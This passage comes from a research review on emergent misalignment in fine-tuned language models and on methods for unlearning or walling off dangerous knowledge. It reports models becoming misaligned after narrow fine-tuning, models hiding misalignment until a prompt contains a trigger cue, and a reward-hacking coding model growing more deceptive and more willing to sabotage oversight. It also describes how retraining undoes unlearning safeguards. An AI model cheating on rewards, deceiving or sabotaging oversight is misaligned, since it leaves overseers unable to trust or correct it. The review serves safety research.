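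The difference probably arises because training builds on whatever signals are available. If the persona direction is missing from the start, the model never learns to use it for misbehaviour, and a short fine-tune may not be long enough for it to learn an alternative. In a finished model, later layers may already use several signals. Some late interventions are still strong, and Vetter and colleagues reduced misalignment rates to about 1% in finished models. But they subtracted a multiple of a feature, which can push the model past neutral in the opposite direction, whereas erasing a subspace only sets it to zero.

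Removal during training also had a drawback, because Nadaf's model stopped giving the narrow bad advice in its training data. Its score on that task fell from 0.902 to zero. That score is based on the same judgements of alignment as the misalignment rate, so it cannot distinguish losing only a bad character from losing the ability to portray one at all.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, managed to keep the narrow fault while blocking most of its spread. They found 20 SAE features in layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B that could both cause and repair misalignment. During fine-tuning they added a penalty for each feature that moved in the harmful direction. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

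λ × (activity now − activity in the original model)²

whenever the activity has increased, and zero otherwise. With features chosen on financial advice, this reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six other kinds of training data. Incoherent answers increased by 2.72 percentage points and success at the narrow task fell by about 4%. The trade-off was better than with persona vectors added during training or steering afterwards.

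With more passes through the data, however, misalignment gradually returned. It still returned when the researchers froze every layer after layer 20, so it did not depend on changes to those later layers. Copying the original model's layer-20 activations into the misaligned model as it wrote eliminated the misalignment, which means that the signal still passed through layer 20. A new search of that layer found other features that could steer misalignment, and penalising both sets kept it lower. Layer 20 was the right place to intervene, but training could also use directions in it beyond the original 20 features.

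### How well the effect carries over

A shared direction is useful across models only if the behaviour itself is reasonably consistent. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, and only two, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, became misaligned in both of their training runs. These two are also among the largest. Misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the coding task. Stopping training early, which doesn't require locating misalignment inside the model, avoided it in five of the seven affected runs while keeping at least 90% of the task performance.

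Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear link between model size and broad misalignment. They trained eight models on 13 datasets and measured the increase in eight kinds of misbehaviour, on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the worst possible result. The average increase was 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B, 0.306 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The choice of training data may explain part of the disagreement between studies. On average across the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, so a study that relies on it will find few affected models. Qwen3.8's unusual architecture may also partly explain its low score, because the training method changed attention in only 16 of its 64 layers.

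Models with the same overall rate of misalignment can also misbehave in different ways. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on Betley's questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in at least one kind of misbehaviour, most often deception. A direction chosen to lower the overall rate could therefore fail to reduce the kind that matters most. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its misalignment rate from zero to 40.7%. Steering with an honesty direction from the original model made the fine-tuned model more honest than the original, but 20.8–24.2% of its answers were still misaligned.

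Misalignment can also persist without showing up in answers to ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred good examples were enough to realign a misaligned GPT-4o. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that models trained partly on good data can still give misaligned answers when the prompt contains certain cues. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful answers. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 25% when told to format its answer as a Python string. Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 good examples also remained misaligned when prompts contained such cues. A persona monitor or edit tested only on ordinary prompts could appear to work while missing this misalignment.

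### Why a brief change may be more compact

Short training favours changes that reuse what a model already has. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned about many kinds of characters in pretraining, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character makes both the narrow bad answers and the character's other habits more likely. Their reinforcement learning experiments support this, because rewarding wrong answers also produced broad misalignment, even though a reward only scores an answer and so provides much less information than a full set of bad answers. Nadaf's subspace is also consistent with this account, because it existed before the fine-tuning.

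The methods probably account for some of the compactness. Most of these studies train low-rank adapters, which restrict the change to each weight matrix to a small number of dimensions, often 32. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that in Qwen2.5 the spread of misalignment depends on whether researchers use such adapters or train all the weights. Comparing a model before and after a short fine-tune also cancels everything the two versions share, so even a modest change stands out. Researchers can't make this comparison for pretraining, because no earlier version of the model is the same in every other respect.

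The persona account may be incomplete. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep different characters distinct. If so, a single strengthened direction would not fully describe the damage, and removing that direction might not repair it.

Misalignment in a deployed model is more likely to come from long training with imperfect rewards than from 6,000 examples of bad code. Wang and colleagues studied one such case, a model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems. It scored zero on their main test of misalignment but had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. The toxic persona feature was also more active in this model, so it may be a useful warning sign beyond the cases used to find it. It is less certain that adjusting the feature would control the misalignment, because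 a model that cheats competently and stays polite has little in common with an exaggerated, villainous persona, and much of its deception could depend on other features.

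## Removing dangerous knowledge

A model that knows enough virology to help develop a vaccine may also know enough to help someone make a weapon. Unlearning is meant to remove the dangerous knowledge from a trained model and leave the rest, usually by training the model further. Suppressing the knowledge may not be enough, because anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public and might restore the knowledge.

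The usual test of unlearning is a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Experts wrote the questions about information close to hazardous knowledge, so that the test would not reveal anything sensitive. Unlearning works if a model's score on these questions falls while its scores on general tests stay the same.

Scores on multiple-choice questions only loosely reflect what a model knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer to the biology questions scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. A low score can also mislead, because a model may still have the knowledge but fail to use it when asked in a particular way.

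### Hidden or removed

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization began in 1948. Imagine a world where it began in 1949, and a model that learned that date and then unlearned it. If unlearning really removes the date, the model's weights should not differ in any predictable way from those of a model that learned and unlearned 1948. In symbols:

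I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning process and Y is the correct answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger tried to recover the unlearned facts. They used facts that reveal little about one another, such as the years of unrelated events. After training Llama 3 8B to unlearn them all, they retrained it on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. The retraining could not teach the model the remaining facts, so any it recovered must still have been in its weights.

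For facts from pretraining, the model recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining, whichever of the three unlearning methods was used. Guessing accounts for part of that figure. If the original model scored 70%, for example, 88% of that would be about 62%. Guessing would score 25%, so about four-fifths of the accuracy above guessing would have returned. Stronger unlearning did not solve the problem. In one test, the forgotten facts still came back, and accuracy fell to 25% on knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

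Facts learned in a brief fine-tune were easier to remove. Deeb and Roger taught the model random birthdays, had it unlearn them, and then retrained it. With two of the three unlearning methods, the model recovered less than 35% of its accuracy. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so these two methods had removed nearly all the birthday information. Many unlearning studies use invented facts like these, so their results may be too optimistic about removing knowledge from pretraining.

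Newer methods resist relearning better but do not prevent it. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports a method that resists relearning better than older ones, but less well than a model retrained without the unwanted data. *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.970 on a combined measure of forgetting and retained quality, compared with 0.828 for the next best method, but both methods did worse after further training. In both studies, the further training used the forgotten facts themselves, which teaches the model those facts again as well as uncovering any that were only hidden. The first study's comparison with a retrained model helps separate the two effects, because that model had no hidden facts to uncover. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) still lists relearning as a critical vulnerability of existing methods.

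Further training can undo a safeguard even when the training text is unrelated to the dangerous topic. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble the activations that harmful text produces. The method quickly stopped working when they trained the model on ordinary text unrelated to biological threats.

### Unlearning in a known location

Unlearning might last longer if it changed the weights that store the knowledge. Hase's team had found that causal tracing is a poor guide to where an edit works, but tracing could have misidentified where the knowledge was stored. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) avoided this uncertainty in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* by choosing the storage location themselves.

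They worked with value vectors. Each neuron in an MLP has one, a fixed list of numbers that the neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activity. The experiment used 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors and two models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B:

1. Teach the model 3,600 of the answers, and let all its weights change.
2. Choose 10% of the value vectors at random, and teach the other 400 answers by changing only those.
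3. Unlearn the 400 answers by changing only the same 10%.
4. Start again from the model in step 2, and unlearn the 400 answers by changing a different random 10%.

As unlearning continues, a model also loses knowledge it should keep. The researchers therefore plotted retention against forgetting throughout unlearning and measured the area under the curve, where a larger area means a better trade-off. They tried four unlearning methods. WGA makes the unwanted answers less likely, NPO and DPO treat them as examples of bad responses, and RMU disrupts the activations those answers produce.

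| Method | Llama, right place | Llama, other place | OLMo, right place | OLMo, other place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Targeting the right place worked better in four of the eight comparisons and worse in the other four, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Five runs per condition were enough to detect a large advantage, but possibly not a small one.

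Lee and colleagues then considered whether the unlearning methods were too indirect to benefit from the right location. They trained each MLP to match its outputs in the model from step 1, which had never learned the 400 answers. Changing the other 10% of value vectors matched those outputs about as well as changing the right 10%.

Unlearning can suppress a fact without deleting it. Suppose one neuron adds 4 to an answer's score. Unlearning can reduce that contribution to zero, or it can make another neuron subtract 4 whenever the first is active. The answer's score is the same either way, but in the second case the fact is still in the weights, and any later training that weakens the second neuron will bring it back.

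### Where the model looks facts up

Other experiments suggest that location does matter. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) divided recall into two stages, lookup in certain MLPs and extraction by later components, much as Meng's team had. Causal tracing picks out components that strongly affect the answer, so it may favour those that do extraction over those that do lookup.

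The researchers edited facts about which sport an athlete plays in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They trained probes to read the sport from each layer and identified the lookup stage as the layers where accuracy rose sharply. They then taught the models wrong sports for 16 or 64 athletes by fine-tuning either the MLPs in those layers or the same number of weights in components chosen by tracing.

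Both kinds of edit changed the answers to the original prompt, but only the lookup edits carried over well to multiple-choice questions. After retraining on the correct sports of half the athletes, models with tracing-guided edits recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information about the other half, compared with about 20% for models with lookup edits. Probes on the early layers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly after the tracing-guided edits, which showed that those edits had left the old fact in place.

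This evidence about relearning comes from only one of the tasks. In another task, which relabelled every athlete in a sport as a golfer, the facts were too easy to relearn for a fair comparison. More varied facts were too hard to relearn, wherever the edit was made. The probe method also works only for facts with a few possible answers, so Guo and colleagues had to find the lookup stage for the varied facts another way.

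Lee's and Guo's results are compatible because the teams measured different things. Lee's team measured forgetting and retention during unlearning, when a cancelled fact looks the same as a deleted one. Guo's team also changed the question format and retrained the models, which can expose a fact that an edit has only cancelled.

The teams also defined "the wrong place" differently. Lee's right and wrong sets of value vectors were both scattered at random through the network, so they could act at the same stages of processing. Guo's team compared different stages. Which neurons an engineer changes may therefore matter little, as long as the change comes early enough in processing to stop the model from retrieving the fact.

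In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested the relearning of knowledge stored in a known location. They taught models with 1 and 7 billion weights the personal details of six groups of invented people, storing each group's details in its own random 5% of the weights available for this purpose. The models were meant to forget three of the groups and remember the rest.

Existing unlearning methods barely targeted the weights that stored the unwanted details. A test on email addresses in the smaller model measured how well the size and direction of each weight's change identified those weights. The best existing method had an AUROC of 0.515, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, while a method that was told the location scored 0.915. The existing method still made the model forget nearly as well.

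The researchers then trained the models to answer questions about other people's details. The informed method leaked the fewest of the forgotten email addresses. This supports the idea that deleting a fact at its source lasts longer than cancelling it elsewhere, but the best existing method did just as well on phone numbers and driving licences. The informed method also used a different training objective, so location may not explain the whole difference. A stricter test would use the same objective on an equally large set of wrong weights, as Lee's team did, and then retrain the model.

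### Keeping knowledge out

Developers can avoid having to find dangerous knowledge inside a model by removing it from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts related to biological threats out of the data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models did about as well on unrelated tests as a model trained on unfiltered data. They also resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about the removed topic, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training withstood.

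Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. When given a relevant passage, the filtered models could answer questions about it. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and a passage containing the answer.

Filtering also depends on accurate labels. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when O'Brien's classifier is set to catch 98% of the hazardous biology texts, only 44% of the texts it flags are hazardous. So a developer has to discard a lot of useful text or let some dangerous text through.

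### Gradient routing

Another approach is to let the model learn the dangerous topic, but only in weights that engineers can delete later. Han's team did something similar in mice when it used the protein CREB to draw a memory into particular neurons and then killed those neurons.

For each batch of text, training calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the model's errors. It then adjusts the weights to reduce those errors. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to control which weights learn from a given text, by setting the gradient to zero for all the others.

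Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking. They tested it by removing biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia:

1. Reserve a small part of each layer for biology. The researchers used one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons.
2. On articles labelled as biology, let the model use all its weights to make predictions, but update only the reserved ones.
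3. On some of the other articles, switch the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
4. On the remaining articles, which may contain some unlabelled biology, train all the weights as usual.
5. When training ends, set the reserved weights to zero.

The researchers compared selective gradient masking with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Judging by how well the model predicted text, masking removed more biology knowledge than either filter. It kept more knowledge of the related subjects than the strict filter did, but less than the weak one.

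Its main advantage is that it tolerates missing labels. In a separate experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on English and Spanish stories and then removed its Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, so 144 million tokens of Spanish could update any of the model's weights. After deletion, the model's Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it. The share of Spanish that leaked into the remaining weights also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

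This tolerance comes from an effect called absorption. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in Spanish, even unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes those weights. This is probably because training most changes the weights that can reduce errors, and the reserved weights are already active and useful on Spanish text.

Shilov and colleagues also measured how much biology text it took to restore the Wikipedia model to the level of an ordinary one. It took about 92 million tokens after selective gradient masking or strict filtering, 85 million after weak filtering, and only 13 million after RMU, which they applied after training. Selective gradient masking resisted relearning partly because it produced a slightly weaker model. Compared with filtered models that were equally good at general text, the later stages of its relearning looked much like those after weak filtering.

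The method takes 5–6% more computation to reach the same performance on general text. The models were also very small, and the tests measured how well they predicted text, not whether they could do anything dangerous.

### Removable modules in larger models

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to models with up to 5 billion weights. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for each dual-use topic, such as virology or cybersecurity. A developer can then delete a topic's modules from the public version of the model and keep them in the version for a trusted laboratory. With four topics, one training run produces 16 possible versions.

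GRAM does not confine knowledge completely. In the tests on scientific text, the shared weights still learned from half of the batches on dual-use topics. Raising this share makes the model better at the topic while the module is present, but the model also retains more knowledge of the topic after the module is removed.

The researchers measured a model's knowledge of a topic as the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would give the same prediction error. A score of 1 means nothing is missing. Even a model that has never seen the topic scores well above 0, because general knowledge of language helps with any text. In a test on children's stories, a model trained without one topic scored 0.65 on that topic, and GRAM scored 0.61 with the topic's module switched off. Both scored 0.99 on a topic they were supposed to keep.

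GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at all seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The gap between what the models kept and what they lost was wider in larger models, perhaps because larger models learn more that is specific to a topic. The researchers trained each model only once at the two largest sizes.

Routing again worked better than filtering when labels were missing. With only half of the training data labelled, GRAM scored 0.60 on the topics it was supposed to remove, while filtering scored 0.85 (lower is better).

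GRAM also resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, whereas further training mostly reversed the effects of an unlearning method applied after the initial training. But this test used only about half a million tokens per topic, far fewer than O'Brien's test. It also used the same number of tokens for larger models trained on more data, which accounts for some of the increase in resistance with scale. Roland and colleagues expect that much more training would partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models.

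It is not yet known how instruction tuning or reinforcement learning would affect the separation. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, none of the company's production models use GRAM, and they may never use it.

### Networks with few connections

With gradient routing, developers choose in advance where a model will store a topic. Another way to make a model's knowledge more local is to limit the number of connections it can use. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, describes models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero. For a set of simple tasks, the smallest circuits that could perform them were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar prediction error. Removing one of these circuits severely impaired the model's performance on the task, so the model depended on it.

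*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights could be explained one at a time, which was not true of ordinary models.

Nobody has to label a topic to train a sparse model, but engineers still have to find the circuit after training. These experiments concern simple behaviours, and a body of knowledge such as virology could involve a great many circuits. The OpenAI researchers also trained sparse models together with maps that translate between the sparse models' activations and those of an existing ordinary model. These maps could help researchers study the ordinary model, but they do not make its knowledge more localized.

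### Topics have labels, but deception mostly does not

Filtering and gradient routing both require deciding which texts belong to the unwanted concept. This is feasible for virology, although the boundary is not always clear. Roland and colleagues warn that no method may be able to separate a dangerous ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

Deception is much harder to label because it is not a topic. Novels, court reports and advice about fraud all describe lies, and a model needs what it learns from such text to recognise scams. If engineers confined that learning to a removable module, deleting the module could remove the ability to recognise scams along with any tendency to deceive. Harmful intent raises the same problem, since a crime report and a criminal's plan can contain much the same information.

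A model may also learn to deceive from rewards for its own answers, which leaves no document to label beforehand. Engineers could try to label the deceptive answers instead, but if they could identify those reliably, they could simply stop rewarding them. Absorption might help if a few clear examples drew the less obvious ones into the same module, but the experiments on it used languages and subjects, which are much easier to tell apart than honest and deceptive answers.

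Nadaf removed a persona subspace during fine-tuning, which comes closest to routing a trait instead of a topic. This method did not need a label for each text, but Nadaf had to know in advance which trait to block.
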